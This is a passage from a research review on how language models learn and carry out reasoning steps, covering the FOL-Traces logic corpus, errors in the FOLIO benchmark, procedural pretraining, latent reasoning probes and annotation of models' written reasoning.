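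One reply is to allow only simple maps, as most studies do. This rules out the extreme cases, but it assumes that models store information in a simple form. Researchers can check part of that assumption by running the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned.

When two candidates pass the causal test equally well, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They found that some internal locations, especially in early layers, passed the causal test well but were poor predictors of correct answers. The model apparently computed the values at these locations whether or not it answered correctly. Choosing by prediction works only if the candidates make different predictions on the inputs tested.

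Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. For people who want to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be enough. That is reasonable for engineering, but less so for settling whether a model really carries a 1, because the rival explanations differ in exactly the steps under dispute. The disagreement over the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms in small networks has partly the same source. The problem is probably worse in large models, because there are many more places to look and nobody can test every candidate.

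### Models trained to be readable

Developers could make models easier to explain instead of improving the explanations. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need and examined what was left.

One task was to close a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. In the remaining circuit, the model detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head later copies the type from that mark to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching one. A person can follow this circuit connection by connection, whereas an ordinary transformer would use many more weights for the same task.

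For a given size, a model with more of its weights set to zero is easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3 8B has hundreds of times that many weights.

The sparse model's readable circuit for quotation marks may not carry over to an ordinary dense model, which was never trained to use few connections and may do the task another way. Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones, so that the readable circuits would help explain the dense ones, but they describe these results as preliminary.

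### The case for and against small models

Tigges and colleagues conclude optimistically that if the same steps appear in models of different sizes, researchers can work them out with less compute in a small model and then check them in a larger one. Researchers did roughly this with Fourier features, finding them first in small networks trained on modular addition and later in pretrained models. Even Chinchilla's departure from the induction-head pattern fits the view that small models are a source of hypotheses, because researchers knew what to look for and could see that it wasn't there.

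Shao and Wu, by contrast, argue that existing studies of how language models work often leave out the most advanced models or use narrow, artificial settings, and so offer "little practical guidance for understanding reasoning in state-of-the-art models". One of their examples is the *Physics of Language Models* series, which includes Allen-Zhu and Li's work on artificial grammars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the related concern that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow.

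The case against generalizing from small models is strongest for abilities that small models lack, because the behaviour that needs explaining is absent. A study of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla could not have found the attention heads that match answers to letters in multiple-choice questions. Similarly, a one-layer model trained to add does not show how a reasoning model comes to abandon a plan after several thousand tokens.

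Shao and Wu's work is weaker as an argument for going straight to large models. They studied models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they identified only which weights change most in training and did not show what the models compute with those weights. Their most striking experiment also worked only at the smallest size, which they learned by repeating it on a larger model. The same check would be just as useful for many of the algorithms found in small networks.

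## A corpus of program-checked logic steps

Researchers who study a finished language model usually know little about its training data. If Llama 3 correctly infers "neither A nor B" from "not (A or B)", outsiders can't tell how often its training text used that rule, how complicated those examples were, or whether they were correct. Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) argue in *FOL-Pretrain* that little is known about how models reason partly because web text is vast, mixed and poorly labelled, which makes it hard to isolate how a model learns to reason. They propose training models on logic examples for which a program has recorded every step and its difficulty.

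The revised version, *FOL-Traces*, appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, and added tests of larger models. "FOL" stands for first-order logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with predicates such as Sunny(*x*) and with the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Lee and colleagues chose it because it is closer to ordinary language than arithmetic is, yet a program can still check it. However, no algorithm can recognise every invalid first-order formula, although one can confirm every valid formula.

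### From a random formula to a checked chain

The generator builds a formula from the outside in. Suppose the chosen depth is 2. The generator first picks "and", "or", "not" or "implies" at random. If it picks "not", it needs one formula of depth 1 to put inside. For that formula it might pick "or", which needs two formulas of depth 0. At depth 0 it picks a letter, so the result could be ¬(A ∨ B), where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

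A second program simplifies the formula one change at a time. It uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to simplify small parts. Elsewhere it applies standard laws, such as removing a double negation or rewriting "A implies B" as "not A, or B". Another is De Morgan's law, which turns ¬(A ∨ B) into ¬A ∧ ¬B, where ∧ means "and". The program repeats this until the formula is fully simplified or the next change would be too large for the program to make. Each formula in the chain is equivalent to the one before, so the chain is a verified trace.

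GPT-4o then replaces the letters with predicates. It receives the abstract form and a list of candidate predicates, and might turn De Morgan's law into

¬(Sunny(*x*) ∨ Breezy(*x*)) → ¬Sunny(*x*) ∧ ¬Breezy(*x*).

The programs produced 1.5 million different rules, which Lee and colleagues turned into 7.4 million training examples (3.5 billion tokens), about five per rule. They also released 8.8 million curated examples, based on textbook rules of inference and existing benchmarks and expanded with language models. The totals are not entirely clear, because an appendix lists 15.26 million random examples with only 1.89 billion tokens, with no explanation for the difference.

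### Measuring the difficulty of a step

Each generated rule has an identifier and six annotations. One of the simplifications listed in the appendix shows what they contain:

A ∧ ¬(A ∨ B) ⇔ A ∧ (¬A ∧ ¬B) ⇔ (A ∧ ¬A) ∧ ¬B ⇔ False ∧ ¬B ⇔ False

| Field | Content | Value for this chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | the template for GPT-4o to fill in | the whole chain |
| Expressions | the formula at each step | the five formulas |
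| Complexity by step | the size of each formula | 6, 7, 7, 4, 1 |
| Elimination complexity | the work the program did to get from each formula to the next | depends on the program's route |
| Program complexity | the total work of generating and simplifying | depends on the program's route |
| Original depth | how many operations are nested in the first formula | 3 |

The size of a formula φ is

*C*(φ) = 1 if φ is a single statement, and otherwise *C*(φ) = 1 + *C*(φ₁) + … + *C*(φₖ),

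where φ₁ to φₖ are the parts that the outermost operation joins. In effect, it counts every letter and every operation. For De Morgan's law, A ∨ B scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so ¬(A ∨ B) scores 4. On the other side, ¬A and ¬B score 2 each, so ¬A ∧ ¬B scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A valid step in a simplification can therefore raise the score, as the first step of the chain above does.

Lee and colleagues call this measure circuit complexity, but in computing theory that term normally refers to the size of the smallest circuit that gives the right outputs. By that definition, the two sides of De Morgan's law are equally complex because they are equivalent. Lee and colleagues instead measure how long a formula is as written. Length may be more relevant for a model that has to read the formula, but a long formula isn't necessarily hard to evaluate. For example, (A ∨ ¬A) ∨ B is true whatever B is, even if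 B is a page-long formula.

The score usually falls over a whole chain. For the 225,177 rules with chains of length 8, the average score falls from 17.4 to 9.6. Only 15 rules have chains of length 25.

### What the program checks

The published generator never produces quantifiers, so the generated part of the corpus is propositional logic, the simpler system that Chen and colleagues used to study truth values in Qwen and Llama. The formulas use first-order notation, such as ¬Sunny(*x*) ∧ ¬Breezy(*x*), but when nothing in a formula refers to every *x* or to some *x*, Sunny(*x*) behaves just like the letter A. A truth table can check any propositional formula, so the limit on checking first-order logic doesn't apply.

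Quantifiers do appear in the curated part. The two listed rule types that contain them have about 132,000 examples, or 1.5% of that part. Another 2.27 million examples of general statements and proofs may include more. But SymPy's step-by-step check covers only the generated rules, and some of the curated rules are wrong. For example, one listed law equates ¬(A ⊕ B) with ¬A ⊕ ¬B, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". If A and B are both true, the first formula is true and the second is false. A similar law for the opposite operation is also wrong. About 33,000 curated examples involve these two operations, and some may repeat the mistakes.

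The check also comes before GPT-4o fills in the predicates. If GPT-4o dropped a "not" or used two names for the same letter, the finished example would be wrong even though its template was right. Lee and colleagues don't describe a check on the finished text. Such errors may be rare, and a second program could look for them, but "verified" strictly applies only to the templates.

### A small model trained on the corpus

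To test the data, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters from scratch, using the GPT-2 small design. Training took about 40 hours on two graphics processors and covered 9.8 billion tokens, so the model saw much of the corpus more than once. They then gave it formulas and checked whether it continued them with "True" or "False". They divided the formulas into three groups by complexity, a score that apparently adds the depth and the number of variables to *C*:

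| Complexity | Training tokens needed for 70% accuracy on new formulas | Final accuracy on new formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 | 3.2 billion | 76% |
| 22 to 32 | 1.1 billion | 87% |
| 33 or more | 1.1 billion | 92% |

The model did best on the most complex formulas. Lee and colleagues read through them and found that long formulas often contained redundant parts that revealed the answer, like A ∨ ¬A above. This suggests that the complexity score is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge whether a formula is true.

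A larger problem is that almost all the answers were "True". In the first version, Lee and colleagues report that 99.6% of the training examples and 95.3% of the test formulas were true. Always answering "True" would therefore have scored 95.3% on the test, higher than the model scored in any of the three groups. The scores don't show that the model learned to evaluate logic, or even that it made full use of the imbalance. The test also seems to have been small. Lee and colleagues mention 127 formulas elsewhere in the same version, and if these were the test set, only six were false. The 2026 version repeats the accuracy scores without mentioning the imbalance.

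Their second experiment tested whether the model's internal vectors distinguish well-formed formulas from broken ones. They deleted one token from each of 50 true formulas and took a single vector for every formula, broken or intact. They measured whether two intact formulas, or two broken ones, had more similar vectors than one of each. The correlation was 0.68 for their model and 0.33 for BERT, an older Google model that learned by filling in missing words. Lee and colleagues suggest that predicting text from left to right makes a model more sensitive to a missing symbol. But their model was trained on billions of tokens of logic and BERT on ordinary text, which could explain the whole difference. Training both designs on the same corpus would separate the two explanations.

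Neither experiment shows how the model processes a formula. Neither version of the paper analyzes a circuit, and Lee and colleagues mention causal interventions as future work. They also prepared a useful test by keeping seven of 21 compound rules out of the curated training data, but they report no results from it. Under one of these seven rules, if "A or B" implies Q, and Q is false, then A and B are both false. This rule combines De Morgan's law with modus tollens, the rule that if A implies Q and Q is false, A must be false. The training data includes both rules separately, so a model that had learned them as general procedures should be able to combine them.

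### Five larger models

The 2026 version tests two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In the first task, Lee and colleagues hid one part of a formula and asked the model to restore it. The missing part could be an operation such as ∧, a predicate name such as Sunny, or a whole component such as ¬Breezy(*x*). In the second task, the model had to complete a chain of simplifications that was missing its last one or two steps. SymPy then checked whether the model's steps were logically equivalent to the correct ones.

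| Model | Hidden parts | Last step | Last two steps | Looser two-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 13% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 54% | 22% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63% | 60% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 76% | 40% | 48% |
| Published average | 46% | 43% | 16% | 27% |

The abstract reports an average of "around 27% on two-step completion". This figure uses the looser measure, which treats the whole chain as one long formula and compares it with the correct chain. The average on the stricter measure is 16%. Both published averages appear slightly too low, since the five models' scores average 32% on the looser measure and 19% on the stricter one.

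When individual steps are scored, a model could pass by repeating the last formula it was shown, because all the formulas in a correct chain are equivalent. If the chain stops at ¬(A ∨ B), for instance, writing ¬(A ∨ B) again scores as well as writing ¬A ∧ ¬B. A high score would therefore not prove that a model can simplify formulas. The low scores are more informative, because copying would have earned full marks. But some of the failures were malformed formulas that SymPy couldn't read, so they may reflect trouble with the notation or the answer format rather than with logic. Phi-3-medium restored only 1% of hidden components, far fewer than the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, which also looks more like a formatting problem than a gap in reasoning.

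Accuracy on step completion fell as the rules became more complex, the opposite of the pattern in the true/false test. The complexity score may predict this task better because a model has to write out a long formula without error. The samples seem to have been small, though. Every step-completion score is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 problems per model, and with that few problems the margin of error could be as much as 14 points either way.

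Lee and colleagues describe the five as reasoning models and conclude that such models may reason less rigorously than people expect. But these are general-purpose models from 2024, not trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The prompts for step completion also told them to give only the missing steps, without explanation. Writing out steps made a very large difference on running sums, so these results are a reasonable baseline for answering directly but can't show how well reasoning models simplify logic.

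### Other logic and proof datasets

Lee and colleagues say their corpus is the only one with verified steps that is large enough for pretraining. They compare it with MATH and GSM8K, collections of math problems in which only the final answers are checked, and with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By their count, the Lean collections have fewer than 100,000 examples.

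The comparison leaves out programs that generate examples on demand. PrOntoQA generates short deductions about invented categories, CLRS-Text produces step-by-step text traces of textbook algorithms such as sorting, and iGSM generates school-style word problems with full solutions. Researchers can use these programs to produce as many examples as they need, and the correct steps are known because the program generates them.

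| Dataset | Size | Are the steps checked? | Main annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 1,430 conclusions | no, only the final label | a formula for every sentence |
| PrOntoQA | generated on demand | correct by construction | the proof behind each answer |
| CLRS-Text | generated on demand | correct by construction | the algorithm's intermediate states |
| iGSM | generated on demand | correct by construction | the number of operations and how they depend on each other |
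| Lean collections | under 100,000 | yes, by Lean | formal statements and proofs |
| FOL-Traces | 7.4 million generated examples | yes, for the templates | the size and difficulty of every step |

The claim that the corpus is unique is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to fixed collections. The annotations are more distinctive. A researcher could use them to select all the steps of a given difficulty, or to compare steps that apply the same law but differ in difficulty. The other advantage is that everyone who uses the release trains on the same examples.

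### Wrong formulas in FOLIO

FOLIO is the usual benchmark for turning English into first-order logic, and people wrote it by hand. Each example has premises, a conclusion and a label for whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. In *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) paired every sentence with a formula and reported that a logic program had verified the formulas. The dataset doesn't include proofs, but a follow-up by Han, Yu and colleagues, *P-FOLIO*, adds human-written proofs with up to 20 steps.

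A program that checks formulas can't determine whether they match the English. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers with training in logic examine all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set (73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions). They found wrong formulas in 117 entries (42.5%). Of these, 29 broke the rules of the notation, for example with mismatched brackets, and 88 were readable but differed in meaning from the English sentence. They also corrected the labels of 17 conclusions (8.4%).

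One conclusion in FOLIO reads "Bonnie performs in school talent shows often." The original formula and the corrected one were:

| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original | InThisClub(bonnie) ∧ Perform(bonnie, schoolTalentShow) |
| Corrected | PerformOftenIn(bonnie, schoolTalentShow) |

The original adds something the sentence doesn't say, a claim about a club. It also uses the predicate Perform, while the premises use PerformOftenIn. People see that these are related, but a logic program treats them as unrelated symbols, so it can't use what the premises imply about Bonnie's performances. It would answer "uncertain" even if the premises settled the question. The label here was "uncertain" anyway, so comparing labels would not have exposed the mistake.

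The figure of 42.5% makes the formulas look worse than they are sentence by sentence, because a set of premises contains about six sentences and counts as wrong if any one of them is. Brunello and colleagues calculate that if each faulty entry has just one faulty sentence, about 82% of the 640 sentences are right. Some of the errors also depend on judgement. For 9.1% of entries, the two reviewers initially disagreed on whether the original formula was correct.

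The corrections raised scores for translating English into logic. Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, Qwen3-30B-A3B from 47.5% to 58.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. Part of the gain may come from better instructions, because the models also received a corrected list of predicates to use. But the original scores understated what all three models could do, especially Gemma, the strongest of them.

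In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) estimated far fewer label errors, 1.5% in the validation set and 3.8% in the training set. They used a theorem prover to derive each label from the formulas. When the result differed from FOLIO's label, language models repaired the formulas until the two agreed or the attempts ran out. This method favours the existing labels, since a wrong label can survive if a model finds a formula that supports it. It also left 39 of the 203 validation examples unresolved. The reviewers' figure of 8.4% is therefore probably closer to the truth.

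The problem was known by 2023, when *LINC* excluded 22 of 204 validation examples, eight of them because the formulas didn't produce the stated label. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports similar mistakes in the training set.

FOLIO's errors also matter for Lee and colleagues' corpus, which used FOLIO and the LogicBench benchmark as sources of logical forms and prompts for its curated part. The first version came out a year before the 2026 corrections, so some of the wrong formulas may have served as models for new examples. Brunello and colleagues suggest having a language model judge every formula, then checking the doubtful ones by hand first. On FOLIO, a reviewer who checked 20% of the entries in this order would reach 90% accuracy, compared with 76% in random order. For the 8.8 million curated examples, checking 20% would still mean reviewing nearly 1.8 million by hand.

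## What annotated and procedural training data has shown

Researchers can train a model on a corpus with known steps, such as FOL-Traces, or use those steps to check for intermediate values inside a model. They can also annotate the reasoning that models write themselves. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with data other than FOL-Traces.

### Brackets before English

Procedural data consists of training examples that a program generates, usually without real-world content. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained transformers on such data before their ordinary training. In some examples, the model had to copy, reverse or sort a random sequence, or remove its duplicates. In others, it had to continue a string of nested brackets, keep track of a stack, or predict the next state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates.

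In the first experiments, researchers trained two-layer models on procedural sequences, such as brackets, and then on a small task. In one task, the model received a list of 30 key-value pairs and had to recall the value for one key. Training on brackets beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the tokens within each procedural sequence removed the benefits, so they must come from the structure of the sequences.

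The benefits also depended on the match between the two tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested which weights carried them by keeping only the attention layers or only the MLPs from the first stage and resetting the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| First stage | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates, all weights kept | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
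| Removing duplicates, only attention kept | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton, all weights kept | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from removing duplicates, MLPs from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Reversed addition starts with the ones digit, so the model can work out each carry before it writes the digit that needs it. Earlier training on removing duplicates made this task much harder to learn, while earlier training on the automaton made it easier. Keeping only the attention layers from the earlier training often worked better than keeping the whole model, so the MLPs had apparently learned something that interfered with the new task.

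The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the benefits of procedural training. The training sharpens attention, but rewarding sharp attention directly did not reproduce the benefits. The training also changes the sizes of the weights, but the benefits vanished when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes.

Larger models then trained on web text, computer code or mathematics problems. The researchers reset the token vectors between the stages, since brackets and random symbols have no counterparts in English. After 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed 55% of the 655 million tokens of web text to match a model that had trained on all of them. The figure was 67% for code and, after 10.4 million procedural tokens, 86% for mathematics. Longer procedural training didn't always help more. The improvement persisted in models with up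 to 1.3 billion parameters.

For English, the useful weights were mostly in the MLPs, and for undocumented Java code they were in the attention layers. Code with comments and mathematics written in words benefited from both. The result for English is surprising because many researchers think MLPs store facts, and procedural data contains none.

Transplanting whole layers shows which ones carry the benefit, but not what they compute. Removing duplicates and matching brackets both require the model to look back for an earlier token, so the attention layers may have learned something like induction heads. Jiang and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

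### Adding solver-checked problems

Brackets and sorting cover only a small part of what people mean by reasoning, so *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) uses programs to generate problems in logic, planning, grammar, causal reasoning and algebra. External solvers, such as theorem provers, check the answers, and some examples include the solution steps.

They added this data to three collections of ordinary text or instructions, each with half a billion tokens, and trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The models gave higher probabilities to the right answers on 15 reasoning tasks. The best mixture was about one-third generated data. However, the models that received generated data also trained on more tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

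A follow-up in August corrected for this. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, kept the number of training updates fixed and replaced 20% of the tokens with generated problems. They compared their collection, by then 50 generators, with Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and Procedural Warmup, which consists of simple symbolic tasks like those of Jiang and colleagues. The largest of their four models had 3 billion parameters. Its average scores over five training runs were:

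| Generated data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH (algorithmic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

Reasoning Core produced a large gain only on DROP, a reading comprehension test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Its other gains were between 0.6 and 1.7 points, while scores typically varied by 0.3 to 1.1 points from run to run. Practice at giving short answers may explain part of the gain on DROP, though Procedural Warmup also has short answers and produced no gain. The ranking of the four collections changed with the model and the length of training.

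The poor results for Procedural Warmup don't contradict *Procedural Pretraining*. Jiang and colleagues trained models on their data before anything else, whereas Sileo and colleagues mixed it into the later training of models that already knew English.

Sileo and colleagues trained on short answers instead of written solutions so that a fixed number of tokens would cover more problems. Their gains are therefore evidence that varied problems with correct answers help, but not that annotated steps do.

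They also checked the generated data for errors and, with the help of language models and human reviewers, confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One scoring program gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank, and one generator produced problems whose conditions could contradict the stored solution. The comparison with their own collection is not fair, because they had already corrected it with the same method. But the defects show that a program can produce errors as systematically as correct examples, as with the wrong laws in the curated part of FOL-Traces.

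Training can also reward steps that pass a check. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models argue separately that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises don't settle it. Lean, a proof-checking language, checked the first two arguments. A valid proof earned a reward for that part of the response alone, so a model could not earn it by guessing the final answer. Average scores on six logic benchmarks were 1.8% to 6.4% higher than with the best alternative method, depending on the model. Lean also helped the models repair failed proofs during testing, so training on checked steps doesn't account for the whole improvement.

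### The same task with and without written steps

To isolate the effect of steps, researchers have to train the same model on the same problems with and without them. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, did this with models of about a million parameters. One task is to find the most deeply nested bracket in a string and list the opening brackets that lead to it. Take this string:

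`([]{()[{}]})`

The answer is `({[{`. In the version with steps, the model learns to write out the string repeatedly, each time removing the shallowest empty pair:

1. `({()[{}]})`
2. `({[{}]})`

Only one path remains, and the model copies its opening brackets. In the other task, the model must find the largest group of siblings that are all empty pairs.

Without steps and with little variety in the training data, models learned almost nothing general. One trained only on strings with a depth of 16 scored 99.8% on new strings of that depth and 0% at other depths. Valle and Reid then trained models on a range of depths or group sizes and left some values out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on values that were missing from training:

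| Values left out | Deepest path, no steps | Deepest path, steps | Largest group, no steps | Largest group, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks within the range | 94.6 | 98.7 | 76.9 | 97.3 |
| The middle of the range | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| The highest values | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| The lowest values | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

With written steps, accuracy rose to at least 97% on values that were missing from the training data but within its range. Accuracy also rose sharply on the highest values, though the models still got a third or more of those wrong, and it fell on the shallowest strings. Those strings have more branches to remove, so their written solutions are longer than any in the training data. The number of removals shouldn't affect a model that had learned to remove the shallowest pair until one path remains. The models could therefore execute the procedure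 reliably at familiar lengths, but hadn't learned it in a form that works at any length.

Steps helped most when one model had to learn both tasks. When every other value was left out, accuracy on the deepest path was 98.6% with steps and 62.7% without them.

Valle and Reid also replaced the steps in the training data with dots, to test whether the extra tokens alone were enough. Accuracy on the deepest path fell below 10%, far worse than with no steps, so extra tokens alone can't explain the benefit. But the dots evidently lowered accuracy themselves, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the content of the steps contributes.

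These results come from the models' answers, which can't show whether a model that writes a shorter string has found the shallowest pair or is following a rule that usually picks it. But the models are small enough to examine closely, and a program can supply the correct value at every step.

### Looking for known steps in hidden states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used known solutions to check models that don't write out their steps. These latent reasoning models feed their final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The study covers two training methods, Coconut and CODI, each applied to GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. The models took six of these hidden steps before answering.

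One test problem is to find how long it takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The known solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden vector into a ranking of possible tokens, as the logit lens does, and searched the top ten. In one Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at a different hidden step, in the right order.

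A solution counted as found only if all its results appeared and the numbers that went into each step appeared earlier. In a more lenient version of the search, numbers from the question counted as already present. The results for arithmetic word problems were:

| Search | Coconut with GPT-2 small | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, lenient | 93% | 65–71% |
| Right answers, strict | 65% | 8–17% |

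The lenient search also found known solutions for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. To check that the search wasn't finding solutions by chance, the researchers looked for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of five such solutions only 2% to 8% of the time.

The lenient search seems fairer because a model can read the 10 and the 3 directly from the question. The gap between the two versions shows how much the result depends on what the researchers require. Most of the models keep the results of steps in a readable form, but not the numbers that produced those results.

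A search may fail to find a step because the model skipped it or solved the problem another way, although Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the second less likely by accepting several known solutions per problem. The search may also miss a value the model did compute, because the value is in a form that doesn't resemble an output token or ranks just outside the top ten. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model did not compute the value.

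Finding the steps doesn't prove that the model used them either. In the base-conversion models of Darade and Thorat, probes recovered a quotient that the answer did not depend on. Dilgren and Wiegreffe came closer to a causal test by changing a number in the question. If the question had 4 crosswords, for instance, the hidden 30 should become 40. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2 small, they could assemble a complete solution for 67% of right answers when every step had to pass three such tests, and for 93% when passing one was enough. The hidden values therefore often change with the question as they would in a real calculation. To show that the answer depends on these values, researchers would have to change the values themselves and check whether the answer changes to match.

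On two sets of logic problems, the latent models nearly always gave the same answer when researchers cut their hidden reasoning short, even when they removed it entirely. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them. The latent models therefore reached their answers mostly without relying on the hidden steps, so searching those steps for known solutions would have been misleading.

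Training on the steps may still have helped. With GPT-2 small, a model trained only on answers scored 76% on the harder logic set, while Coconut scored 98%. The researchers then trained single models that could answer either immediately or after hidden steps. For Coconut, the two modes were equally accurate on both logic sets, and for CODI they were within 0.4 points. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the solutions rather than from extra computation during the test. Similarly, the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues needed written products early in training but not afterwards.

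Coconut and CODI learn from correct solutions, which probably makes those solutions easier to find inside the models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that their methods may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning without such solutions.

### Labelling what reasoning models write

Reasoning models write out their steps without labelling them, and a long solution includes plans, calculations, doubts and abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides such a text into short steps and links each step to the later ones that depend on it. For example, it splits "So the area is 40, but I should check" into a piece of reasoning and a plan. It uses 14 kinds of link, including inferring, verifying and contradicting.

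Four of the researchers annotated 31 solutions by hand, with two people assigned to each. They agreed closely, scoring 0.89 for the kind of step and 0.92 for the links, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Google's Gemini models then annotated 1,260 solutions containing 247,700 steps. These solutions came from five models, three of them trained for reasoning, and covered competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics.

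The automatic labels are less reliable than the human ones. Against the hand-annotated solutions, Gemini's labels scored 0.87 for kinds of step but only 0.65 for links, on a measure that combines missed and false labels. The score for links was 0.87 on 30 new solutions, where the researchers compared Gemini's labels with their own corrected versions of them. That procedure favours Gemini, because a reviewer is more likely to accept an existing label than to choose the same one independently.

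These links let the researchers trace what happened to mistakes. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the faulty steps did not connect to a final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A program that rejects every solution containing a mistake would therefore discard many good ones. Lee and colleagues interpret the weak connection between mistakes and wrong answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. This interpretation fits the 6.0% better than the 79.6%, because a model that drops a faulty idea and says so is reporting its reasoning accurately.

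Comments such as "that looks right" also gave some indication of whether a step was correct. Steps that a model approved of were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it was unsure about and 45.6% for those it criticised. Another language model judged which steps were correct, so these figures are approximate.

The researchers then compared the links in the text with dependencies inside a model. They used Thought Anchors, a method from Bogdan and colleagues that blocks attention to one step and measures how much the model's predictions for a later step change. If the text reflects the computation, the steps with the largest effects on a later step should be the ones the text links to it. For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the method predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps.

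This mismatch is real, but it doesn't prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful. If a model calculates that a side is 13, repeats the number two lines later and then uses it, blocking the original calculation may have little effect because the model can read the 13 from the repetition. A backup attention head can hide the importance of a main one in the same way. Blocking a neighbouring sentence may also change the wording of the next one without affecting its logic. The automatic links also contain errors, so even a perfect internal measure could not have matched them exactly.

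For the same reason, researchers shouldn't assume that the labels describe the model's computation. The vector injections in *AlgoTrace* come closer to a causal test, and annotated links could help researchers choose which steps to test this way.

### An experiment that would join the strands

The training studies show that data changes what models can do, but they rarely examine the models' internal procedures. The searches for known steps do look inside, but in models trained on those very steps. A single experiment could combine the two approaches:

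1. Train several copies of a small model on the same mixture of ordinary text and logic problems. One copy sees only the answers, one also sees the correct steps, and one sees steps taken from other problems. Repeat each with several random seeds.
2. Save the models at many points during training. At each point, use the recorded steps to search for an intermediate value, such as whether B is true in "A implies B, and B implies C".
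3. Replace that value with one from another problem and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. Run the same search on an untrained model as a control.
4. Repeat the test on a broadly trained model, using ordinary sentences as well as formulas.

The copy with mismatched steps would show whether the content of the steps matters, as the shuffled sequences did in *Procedural Pretraining*. The last stage addresses a problem with all generated data. Program-made examples have regular wording, a known set of rules and usually exactly the facts needed, so a model may learn a procedure that works on them but never use it on ordinary text. The difficulty scores in FOL-Traces would help researchers compare steps of similar size, although they would first have to balance its true and false formulas.

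If the value controlled the answer in both the small model and the large one, and both failed on the same kinds of problem, that would be good evidence that they use the same procedure. If it controlled the answer only in the small model trained on steps, the annotations would have taught that model a procedure that broad training doesn't produce.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) starts from circuits in models trained on natural text and traces them back to particular training examples. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares models before and after training for mathematical reasoning, and reports that some attention heads had a negligible role before the training and a critical one afterwards. It contrasts this with earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, in which further training on tracking objects mainly strengthened mechanisms the model already had.

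The closest match is *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, by Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026). They looked for induction heads, function vectors and self-repair in models trained on different data. Function vectors are compact internal summaries of a task that a model infers from examples in the prompt. Self-repair is the kind of compensation that backup heads provide.

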